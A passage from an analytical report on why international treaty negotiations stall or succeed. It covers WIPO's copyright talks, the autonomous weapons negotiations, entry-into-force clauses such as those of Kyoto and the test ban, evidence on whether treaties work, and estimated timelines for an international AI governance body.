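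The number of ratifications required explains much less. UNESCO's conventions on world heritage (1972) and on shipwrecks and other underwater heritage (2001) each needed 20 to enter into force. By KEI's dates, the first took three years and the second more than seven. Several countries with long coastlines or large navies had disliked the terms of the underwater heritage convention, which passed by a vote rather than by consensus.

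A strict condition for entry into force stops a treaty from taking effect without the countries that matter most. WIPO's treaties often take effect without those countries.

### Does money matter?

Unlike WIPO, the other five agencies depend mainly on their members' contributions, which in theory should make them less patient with stalled talks. A government that wants a treaty may also have to pay for the talks, and a sponsor has good reason to want a result. Kummer Peiry recounts that Switzerland funded the negotiation of a 1989 convention on hazardous waste, including the final conference.

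The evidence that income affects pace is thin, though. The ILO abandoned its contract-labour convention quickly, but its rule of two successive conferences explains that just as well as its income does. WHO had already cut its budget when the United States, its largest government donor, left, but its members have held nine rounds of talks on the pandemic annex since July 2025. Income may affect pace more over twenty years than over two, but none of these cases has lasted long enough to tell.

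### How far eight treaties can be trusted

In the first table, the median ratification time is less reliable than the median time to adoption. UNESCO's members decided on the underwater convention in November 1997 and adopted it in November 2001, and it entered into force in January 2009. If the UNESCO row used that convention instead of the cultural one, the median time to adoption would rise only from 3.5 years to 3.8, but the median ratification time would rise from 2.3 years to 4.2, close to WIPO's 4.8. So the claim that other agencies' treaties are ratified faster than WIPO's depends partly on which UNESCO treaty is in the table.

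The time to entry into force also varies widely within an agency. WHO's two finished treaties took 21 and 70 months, and the ILO's have taken from about one year to ten. One or two cases from each agency are too few to separate the effect of the agency from that of the subject, the decade or the terms for entry into force.

A larger gap in this comparison is that it leaves out failures. Every treaty in this section was adopted, because a failed treaty has no adoption date to look up. WIPO's median rose from 6 years to 16 once it included the subjects without a treaty, so only the 6-year median is comparable with these eight treaties. The other agencies have failures too, such as contract labour at the ILO. The ILO also screens out many subjects before they start, since a topic reaches its conference only after agreement has grown in the Governing Body that members should act. Finding out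 whether WIPO's 16 years is unusual would require a list of every treaty proposal at the other five agencies, including those that never left committee.

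## Why some negotiations finish and others stall

The UN agencies differ in so many ways that comparing their treaties does not show what causes delays. Pessimists usually blame the number of states and the consensus rule, while optimists blame a lack of political will or a conflict over who will bear the cost of a rule.

Part of the pessimists' case is that consensus becomes less likely as more states take part. Suppose each of WIPO's 193 members has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14 per cent. With only two states, it is 98 per cent. If a two-thirds vote were enough, the text would almost certainly pass even with 193 members.

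That calculation assumes that every state is equally likely to object and that every subject is equally likely to provoke an objection. WIPO's record is a good test of the second assumption.

### Two subjects in one committee

WIPO's copyright committee took the Marrakesh Treaty from formal proposal to adoption in four years, but it has worked on the broadcasting treaty for 28. Both negotiations had nearly the same members and consensus rule, so neither membership nor the rule can explain why only the Marrakesh Treaty was finished.

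| | Marrakesh Treaty | Broadcasting treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | one copyright exception, for printed works and one group of readers | new rights for an industry, with no agreement on recordings or internet-only companies |
| Opponents | the United States, the EU and publishers at first, all of whom gave way | the United States, the African Group and Canada oppose rights over recordings, which the EU and Japan want |
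| Deadline | a conference six months away, called while several issues were still open | a conference in 2007 that depended on prior agreement, then targets that members missed without penalty |
| Host | Morocco | none, because no conference has met |
| Public case | blind people could not get books | broadcasters lose money to signal piracy |

Comparing two treaties cannot show which of five differences mattered most, but the committee's other negotiations narrow the possibilities. Delegates finished the film performers' treaty in 2012 without a public campaign comparable to the blind readers'. They have not finished the proposed exceptions for libraries and schools, although these would help people whom most voters sympathize with. A good public case helped change minds in Washington and Brussels over Marrakesh, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for finishing a treaty.

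The host probably mattered least. Governments offer to host a conference when they expect it to succeed, so a host is mostly a result of progress. Delegates met a fixed deadline in Marrakesh, but the film performers' conference of 2000 also had fixed dates and failed over a single article. A deadline seems to work when the remaining disagreement is small enough that governments would rather concede than go home without a treaty.

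That leaves scope and opposition, which are closely related. Opponents of the Marrakesh Treaty had to give up little. American law already allowed what the treaty required, and publishers mainly feared later treaties. Negotiators could reassure them with the three-step test, a limit on copyright exceptions that was already in force. In the broadcasting talks, removing the rights over recordings would satisfy most objectors, but those rights are what the supporters want most. The film performers' compromise, which left the disputed point to national law, would give broadcasters little that they don't already have.

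The comparison therefore favours the explanation based on who pays over one based on lack of will, since Japan and the EU have pushed for the broadcasting treaty for decades.

The comparison also cannot show what would have happened under a different procedure, because both subjects went through the same one. Under a two-thirds voting rule, members might have adopted a broad broadcasting treaty years ago or dropped the subject. The best evidence that consensus causes stalls is that WIPO's majority got two long-stalled drafts, on genetic resources and designs, to diplomatic conferences once it was ready to vote in 2022.

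But talks can also stall when decisions don't require consensus or when few countries take part. Delegates to the International Labour Organization decide by vote, yet they failed to finish a convention on contract labour in 1998. The industrialized countries that have discussed patent law among themselves since 2005 have no treaty and still disagree about whose law would have to change.

### What the statistics can explain

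Much larger samples exist outside WIPO. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the dates when governments announced each negotiation and reached a deal, and found an average gap of 28 months. This measure is close to a treaty's negotiation time and excludes ratification.

They used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something lasts. It estimates the rate at which talks finish at any moment, given that they have not finished yet:

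h(*t*) = h₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Here h₀ is a baseline rate that all the talks share, each *x* is a feature of the talks, and each β is an estimate of how much that feature matters. A negative β means slower talks. The last column below converts the estimates into percentages.

| Feature of the talks | β | Effect on the rate of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries (logarithm) | −0.64 | doubling the number cuts the rate by 36% |
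| Countries from more than one region | −0.69 | halves the rate |
| Trade as a share of GDP (logarithm) | 0.59 | doubling the share raises the rate by 50% |
| Income per person (logarithm) | 0.25 | doubling income raises the rate by nearly a fifth |

This is the best statistical support for the view that having more negotiating parties causes delay. The income gap between partners had no measurable effect, which weakens the view that conflicts over cost cause delay. But income is a crude measure of such conflicts. The United States and the EU are both rich and have disagreed over film performers, broadcasting and patents.

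The effect of the number of participants is less certain than it appears in the table. When Moser and Rose controlled for both whether one side was a trade bloc and whether the EU or the United States took part, the estimated effect fell by about a fifth and its margin of error widened to include zero.

The estimate also fits WIPO badly. Taken literally, it implies that 193 countries would finish talks at about one-nineteenth the rate of two, so a deal that two countries could reach in two years would take WIPO's members nearly forty. Yet they have adopted seven treaties, each within eight years of starting work on it. No trade agreement in the sample had nearly so many parties, so the formula may not hold for a group that large. Regional groups at WIPO also often speak for dozens of governments, so fewer parties bargain than the membership suggests.

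Moser and Rose also list the rounds of world trade talks, which they say grew longer as more countries joined. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round in six months, while the 123 in the Uruguay Round took 91 months. But the rounds that began in 1955 and 1960 had 26 participants each, fewer than the 38 in the 1950 round, and lasted more than twice and three times as long, respectively. The later rounds also covered many more subjects. The Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property, so its length could be due as much to its agenda as to its size.

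Treaties can also be delayed after adoption, while states decide whether to sign and ratify them. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, examines 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 that were open to every state and dealt with worldwide concerns. It tests whether countries that sent larger delegations to the negotiations signed and ratified sooner. Elsig and Milewicz theorize that diplomats who helped write a text and traded concessions with colleagues feel committed to it and urge their governments to sign.

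States with larger delegations tended to sign sooner but not to ratify sooner, because domestic politics mattered more for ratification. For example, the number of signatories to the UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of September 2001, but many of those states then took a long time to ratify it.

Elsig and Milewicz also argue that consensus builds support for a treaty, because no delegation can be ignored and each therefore has a reason to propose wording. Consensus slows the writing of a treaty, but if they are right, it may bring in more signatures afterwards, though the benefit would end there. However, they did not compare consensus with voting, and a government that already likes a treaty may send more people to write it.

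*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines how long states took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States took longer to join treaties with strong obligations, and longer when they had a rivalry with another state. They were faster to join treaties that were precisely worded and treaties that delegated more, which usually means giving an outside body the power to interpret or enforce the rules. There was only weak evidence that belonging to alliances speeds up ratification.

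These results explain how long states take to ratify, and they support the view that a treaty's burdens cause delay. An AI safety treaty between the United States and China would combine strong duties with intense rivalry, the two features that slowed ratification. Independent inspectors might help, since a government that can check on its rival has less to fear from joining.

The finding on precise wording suggests that negotiators who leave a text vague to get it adopted may lose the time they saved when governments come to ratify it. But the cause could run the other way, since governments that already agree find it easier to be precise.

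All three studies cover only agreements that governments concluded, so they can explain why one treaty took longer than another but not why some subjects never produce a treaty. None of them measured political will directly, and it is hard to see how anyone could, except by looking at what governments were prepared to give up.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running treaty talks on a use of AI concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties work by consensus. Experts met informally on the subject in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

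The group's instructions have changed slowly. In December 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025).

The consensus rule also covers procedure, so a government can hold up a meeting before anyone discusses weapons. In November 2024, Russia refused to approve the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted the role of observers, so the whole annual meeting took place informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

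The group did produce a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over such weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The same article reported that the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, did not expect a binding agreement in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in August that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to United Nations (2026), but American and Russian opposition had weakened the text.

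The parties then had to decide at their review conference in November whether to start treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

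*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
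| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The Associated Press reported that the result was two more years of talks with no commitment to binding rules. The group's 2021 instructions already used the verb "elaborate", but asked only for possible measures. The group now has to write an instrument, and the parties will decide whether it should be binding once it is drafted.

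The number of states does not explain this outcome well. About 100 of them were willing to go ahead, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, as opponents of binding rules. Talks limited to the main producers would have kept the objectors and lost most of the supporters. A smaller negotiation helps only if it leaves out the objectors, and here they are the countries whose weapons the treaty would restrict.

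Earlier CCW talks suggest that it matters how much governments have to give up. Under the same consensus rule, though with fewer parties, governments adopted a binding ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions in 2003. Armies did not yet depend on blinding lasers, so they lost little by giving them up. AI-assisted weapons, by contrast, are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

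The consensus rule let a few governments block a mandate that a hundred wanted, but the majority also had a way around it. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, points to Article 8 of the convention. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to every state.

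By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, one more than the minimum. They did not use Article 8 to get past Russia in November. They may have doubted that all 66 would keep to that position, since joining a general statement is easier than answering a formal letter that Washington and Moscow will read. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so Russia could claim a veto again at the end.

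The other option is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997. This has become less attractive because several European countries have recently left the landmine ban, citing threats from Russia. Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons may not want to accept them if Russia does not.

So the majority in Geneva had two ways to get binding rules without the United States and Russia, but has so far preferred a weak text that keeps them in the negotiations. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador told reporters on the last day. The text was weak because it needed consensus, and the other states accepted it because they wanted to include those that would bear most of the burden.

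### What would settle it

The autonomous weapons talks may test whether the consensus rule is what delays a treaty. The majority could start negotiations without consensus by using Article 8 or by winning a vote in the UN General Assembly. If a binding treaty followed within two or three years, that would show the rule had been holding up adoption. If the majority can call a conference and does not, or if the conference gets stuck on the same articles, the rule was mostly a convenient excuse.

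WIPO's members could run a similar test on broadcasting by voting to call a conference, as they were ready to do for other treaties in 2022. I expect the conference would fail, as the one in 2000 did, because voting to meet would not settle who owns the rights in a recording.

A statistical answer would need a list of treaty proposals, including failed ones, that records the voting rule, the number of states and which governments would have to change their laws. WIPO's eighteen subjects are not enough, because they all went through the same procedure. Adding proposals that came before the International Labour Organization, which votes, would allow a comparison. If subjects that require governments to change their laws stall about as often there as at WIPO, majority voting alone would do little to speed up a new AI body.

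## Whether quick rules bind the states that matter

If the majority of states negotiating in Geneva made their own treaty on autonomous weapons, they would finish sooner, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States. Other quick rules have had the same weakness. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations needed no ratifications and took effect on schedule, but they do not bind the United States.

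In a new treaty, the choice between speed and coverage usually depends on the clause that sets the conditions for entry into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves those conditions to the negotiators. They can require a few ratifications from any states and risk a treaty that the main states haven't joined, or they can require the main states to ratify first, which lets those states hold it up.

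*Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, a student paper by Diallo (2014), compared 74 treaties in four fields. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties required particular states or groups of states to join before it took effect. Diallo argues that human rights treaties are loosely worded and mainly serve to spread norms, so a low threshold suits them because it brings them into force sooner. With environmental treaties, by contrast, a country may cut its emissions while others do not, and so pay for a benefit that everyone shares. A demanding entry-into-force clause protects that country from being bound alone. According to a UN study that Diallo cites, officials often look at the clause when they debate whether to ratify.

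| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Time from adoption | Some large states outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO genetic resources treaty (2024) | any 15 states | not yet in force | |
| WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996) | any 30 states | 5 years 2 months | Germany, France, UK, China, India |
| IMO ship-recycling convention (2009) | 15 states with 40% of merchant tonnage and enough recycling yards | 16 years 1 month | China, United States |
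| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption of the listed gases | 1 year 3 months | China, India |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including rich ones with 55% of rich countries' emissions | 7 years 2 months | United States, Australia |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | 11 months | Russia |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | the United States, the UK, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | 1 year 8 months | China, France, India |
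| Nuclear test ban treaty (1996) | 44 named states | not in force after 30 years | |

Requiring more ratifications before the Copyright Treaty could take effect did little for its coverage, because every state's ratification counts equally. A higher threshold delays a treaty without favouring the states that matter most.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialized countries that accounted for a set share of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It had the 55 ratifications by May 2002 but took another two and a half years to reach the emissions share. Haftel and Thompson (2011) point out in *Delayed Ratification* that almost a hundred states signed the protocol but were free to ignore its targets until 2005, and that its future was in serious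 doubt.

Under a clause of this kind, a state can block a treaty alone if the other states' combined share falls below the threshold, which for Kyoto was 55 per cent. The United States had 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4, so neither could block the protocol alone. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining countries had 63.9 per cent, but only 46.5 without Russia, so Russia had a veto. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November.

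The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force clause counted only rich countries' emissions, which left out China and India. Those two countries also had no limits under the protocol, and the countries that did have limits produced less than a third of the world's carbon dioxide when it took effect.

The Paris Agreement has almost the same clause, based on shares of world emissions, and took effect in 11 months. It was far easier to accept because each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016. President Obama joined without asking the Senate, where approving a treaty takes a two-thirds vote. His successor also left without asking the Senate in 2020, and after rejoining in 2021 the United States left again in January 2026. The clause applies only to entry into force, so the agreement stayed in force both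 times without its second-largest emitter.

### Forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a reference page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The listed states are members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb.

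India objected to being on the list, and in August 1996 it blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions need consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. The list did not change, though, so India could still block the text's entry into force.

By August 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The declaration of a 2025 conference on the treaty, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, regretted that the remaining states had made no progress for many years.

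Under the clause, a state that ratifies is not bound by the ban until the other 43 have ratified too, so China could have gone first without being bound before the United States. It preferred to wait. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, wrote in 2010 that China would probably ratify if the United States did. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996 but, as Haftel and Thompson recount, could not get the 67 votes he needed in the Senate.

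The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect. Of more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades, and India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all of those publicly known. The decline is partly due to moratoria that Moscow and Washington declared before the treaty existed. A commission in Vienna already runs the treaty's monitoring stations, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. States can also abandon voluntary restraint more easily than a binding ban, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

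Requiring named states to ratify does not always block a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three, and all three had written it and wanted it. But a treaty can stall even when only two states must ratify, as is normal for bilateral treaties. Haftel and Thompson found that both countries had ratified about half of some 2,500 bilateral investment treaties within two years of signature. At the end of 2005, a quarter of those signed were not in force. Some of these were recent, but Brazil had signed fourteen in the 1990s and ratified none.

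### Fifteen states or two

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States hosts 70 per cent of the computing used to train the most capable AI models, China 15 per cent, five other countries 2 per cent each, and the other 186 UN members 5 per cent between them.

If governments adopted a treaty that limited AI training runs and took effect after any 15 ratifications, it would take about four years to enter into force at the pace of WIPO's Copyright and Beijing treaties. None of the first four states to ratify WIPO's genetic resources treaty hosts a leading AI developer. If the AI treaty's first 15 members were similar, and had average shares among the 186 countries that together hold the last 5 per cent of the computing, the limits would cover about 0.4 per cent of it. If all 186 joined, the treaty would include nearly every UN member and cover 5 per cent.

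| Clause in the AI treaty | States that could each block it | Least coverage on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| any 15 states | none | close to zero |
| states with 80% of the computing | United States | 80% |
| states with 90% of the computing | United States, China | 90% |
| United States and China by name | United States, China | 85% |

Raising the required share from 80 to 90 per cent gives China a veto. At 80 per cent, the United States and the five smaller hosts could bring the treaty into force without China, but the United States would be unlikely to accept that. The last three clauses therefore have much the same effect in practice, since the treaty would not enter into force until both countries joined.

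Computing is also harder to assign to countries than shipping tonnage. Each ship has a flag, but an American company can train a model in a data centre in the Gulf, and negotiators would have to decide which country's share that computing counts towards. The shares could change a lot during a few years of ratification. Kyoto's negotiators avoided disputes by fixing the percentages in advance, but the figures were 15 years old when the protocol took effect.

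A treaty could use both kinds of clause. Once fifteen states had ratified it, a secretariat would start work and members would have to report serious incidents. The limits on training would apply only once the main host countries had joined. Those limits might be delayed as long as the test ban has been, but members would have a working body in the meantime, and no country would have to restrain its companies while its rivals carried on.

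### Do treaties change what states do?

Waiting for wider coverage is worthwhile only if a treaty changes the behaviour of the states it binds. The broadest attempt to measure whether treaties do so is a 2022 synthesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects".

The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects with statistics. Only about 82 reported enough detail to be combined, and these covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with team member Mathieu Poirier. The studies measured different things, such as trade, child labour and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a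 measure of uncertainty). A larger sample raises this score even when the effect is no bigger, so the method is better at detecting an effect than at showing its size.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties had consistent effects in the intended direction, but finds no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. The paper also compares four features that negotiators can choose. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it.

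Treaties negotiated by fewer states also seemed to do better, though the pattern was only suggestive. Poirier and Hoffman think consensus among many governments may gradually weaken a treaty's text.

Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. This is awkward for anybody designing an entry-into-force clause. Hoffman credits negotiation, which spreads new norms among governments. The test ban fits this explanation, since most testing stopped even though the treaty never took effect. But governments also tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do, and a study that measures from signature would count those actions as effects of the treaty.

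This problem, known as selection, affects most of the research that the team combined. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested how serious it was in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* They repeated 94 analyses from 16 published studies of matters that had little to do with trade, adding a variable for whether a country belonged to the WTO or its predecessor. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" in about 34 per cent of them, more than three times the share expected by chance. It appeared to reduce torture, for example. When they used the convention on trade in endangered species instead, joining it appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent. Countries that join such agreements differ from others in unmeasured ways, and the usual statistical corrections did not remove the problem.

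That criticism most weakens the synthesis's positive findings. Two of the largest benefits it found outside trade were lower child labour and easier migration among members of the old trade agreement, the sort of result that Chaudoin and colleagues distrust. The criticism gives less reason to think the other treaties worked, because selection usually makes a treaty look better than it is. Human rights treaties may be an exception. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit.

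Selection does not prove that treaties are powerless. Simmons and Hopkins argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards. Comparing members with non-members also misses any change that a treaty causes in both. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of the treaties without measurable effects may not have been studied well enough.

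### A treaty without penalties

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, a treaty without enforcement is unlikely to be worth the effort and may do harm. The evidence is too weak to establish this as a general rule, but it does shift the burden of proof. Supporters of an AI treaty that relied on reports and peer pressure would need a reason to expect it to do better than the average treaty of its kind.

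The Montreal Protocol, the obvious environmental success, had trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) describes these sanctions and gives even more credit to the fund that helped poorer members switch to other chemicals. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) found more generally that treaties offering assistance attract substantially more members. Money and trade measures can thus bring in states that would otherwise stay out, but mostly states weaker than those providing the money or imposing the measures.

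Nobody could easily fine the United States or China, or gain much by expelling either from an AI body. The penalty each would take seriously is the other's return to unrestricted training. The same threat exists in nuclear testing, where the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that one test could set off others. This threat works only if each side can tell when the other has broken the limits. Oversight had no measurable effect by itself in the synthesis, but a treaty between two rivals would need it to make the penalty possible. Leaving out inspections to get a quicker text would therefore remove the enforcement too.

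## How long an international AI body would take, and how it could fail

The United Nations has two bodies for artificial intelligence, and neither can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together to discuss policy. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), about two years after Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory group on AI and eleven months after all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding pledge to cooperate.

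| Step | Date | Time since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly creates the panel and the Dialogue | August 2025 | |
| Ceremonial launch of the Dialogue | September 2025 | 1 month |
| Guterres announces that the panel is in place | February 2026 | 6 months |
| First working session of the Dialogue, in Geneva, and the panel's preliminary report | July 2026 | 11 months |
| The Dialogue's chairs publish an 18-page summary | September 2026 | 13 months |
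| Second session, in New York | planned for May 2027 | 21 months |

Most of these dates come from *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a blog post by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The first working session came eleven months after the decision, which is quick for the UN, and 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva.

Interest in AI has also grown. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's yearly debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But members will not review the two bodies' powers until 2027 or 2028. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the bodies' creation while advising Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that he expected no material change at the UN in the short run.

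### Singapore's proposal

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider every possibility, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also thought AI might need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. He thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake had made it too late to halt development, so he did not ask for a halt.

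*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported the speech as a proposal, but the wording was more tentative than the headline. At an Asia Society discussion that week, Balakrishnan was still asking, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026).

Other governments made similar calls in the same week. President Erdogan of Turkey asked for a common international legal framework. The EU and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway in favour of binding government oversight of the most advanced AI models. But in November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

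Singapore could probably start negotiations without American consent. The General Assembly opened the climate talks by resolution, and most of its resolutions need only a simple majority. Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*), or 56 per cent of the UN, although membership does not commit a government to Singapore's view of AI. Singapore also has recent experience, since its ambassador Rena Lee presided over the talks that produced the High Seas Treaty (Asia News Network, *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*).

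### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The American position has hardly changed in a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he repeated this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In September 2026 he accepted international dialogue but warned the Council that it must not "drift toward global governance". The administration would rather other countries adopted American technology and the standards that come with it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

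In July 2026, China's President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, recommend a global system centred on the UN. They wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. It is not a government document, but it presents Beijing's initiatives approvingly. China gives up little by backing UN rules while the United States refuses to join them, so its support is hard to test. Meanwhile, China has founded its own AI organization.

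The EU has gone furthest in formal commitments, since it signed both the September declaration and the Council of Europe's AI convention. It has been less flexible about sharing technology, which poorer countries are likely to want in return for accepting limits.

The United States and China have moved faster with each other than either has with the UN. Their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, and researchers at Fudan University (2026) credit that meeting with bringing AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators then took up AI during trade consultations. At a September summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to statements from both capitals reported in Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI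 safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

After a third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's version records calls for cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments got this far in six months, and none of it is binding.

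### Five routes and their precedents

The table below estimates how long each of five routes to international AI rules would take. The ranges start when governments formally take up the work and cover only efforts that succeed. A "detailed rule" means one specific enough for an inspector to check, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model.

| Route | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force | Years to a first detailed rule | Main precedents |
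|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding forum | 1–2 | never | 3–4, as a recommendation | UN panel and Dialogue |
| Framework convention | 1–5 | 3–7 | 6–14 | climate, tobacco, ozone |
| Standing body with tacit acceptance | 1–3 | 2–10 | 3–13 | ICAO, IAEA, IMO |
| Detailed worldwide treaty | 4–18 | 7–24 | 7–24 | WIPO's treaties |
| Deal between the United States and China | 3–9 | 3–12 | 3–12 | Soviet–American arms control |

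The durations behind the table are historical. The choice of precedents, and therefore every range, is this reference's own judgement.

The low estimate for the forum is eleven months, the time the UN General Assembly took after the Compact of September 2024 to create the panel and the Dialogue. The high estimate is two years and eight months from the Compact, which assumes that the chairs of the next session, who are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities, succeed in May 2027. Counting from the advisory group of 2023 adds about a year to each figure. WIPO's members took a similar time, from 2005 to 2007, to agree on the 45 recommendations of the Development Agenda.

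Three conventions give most of the figures for the second route.

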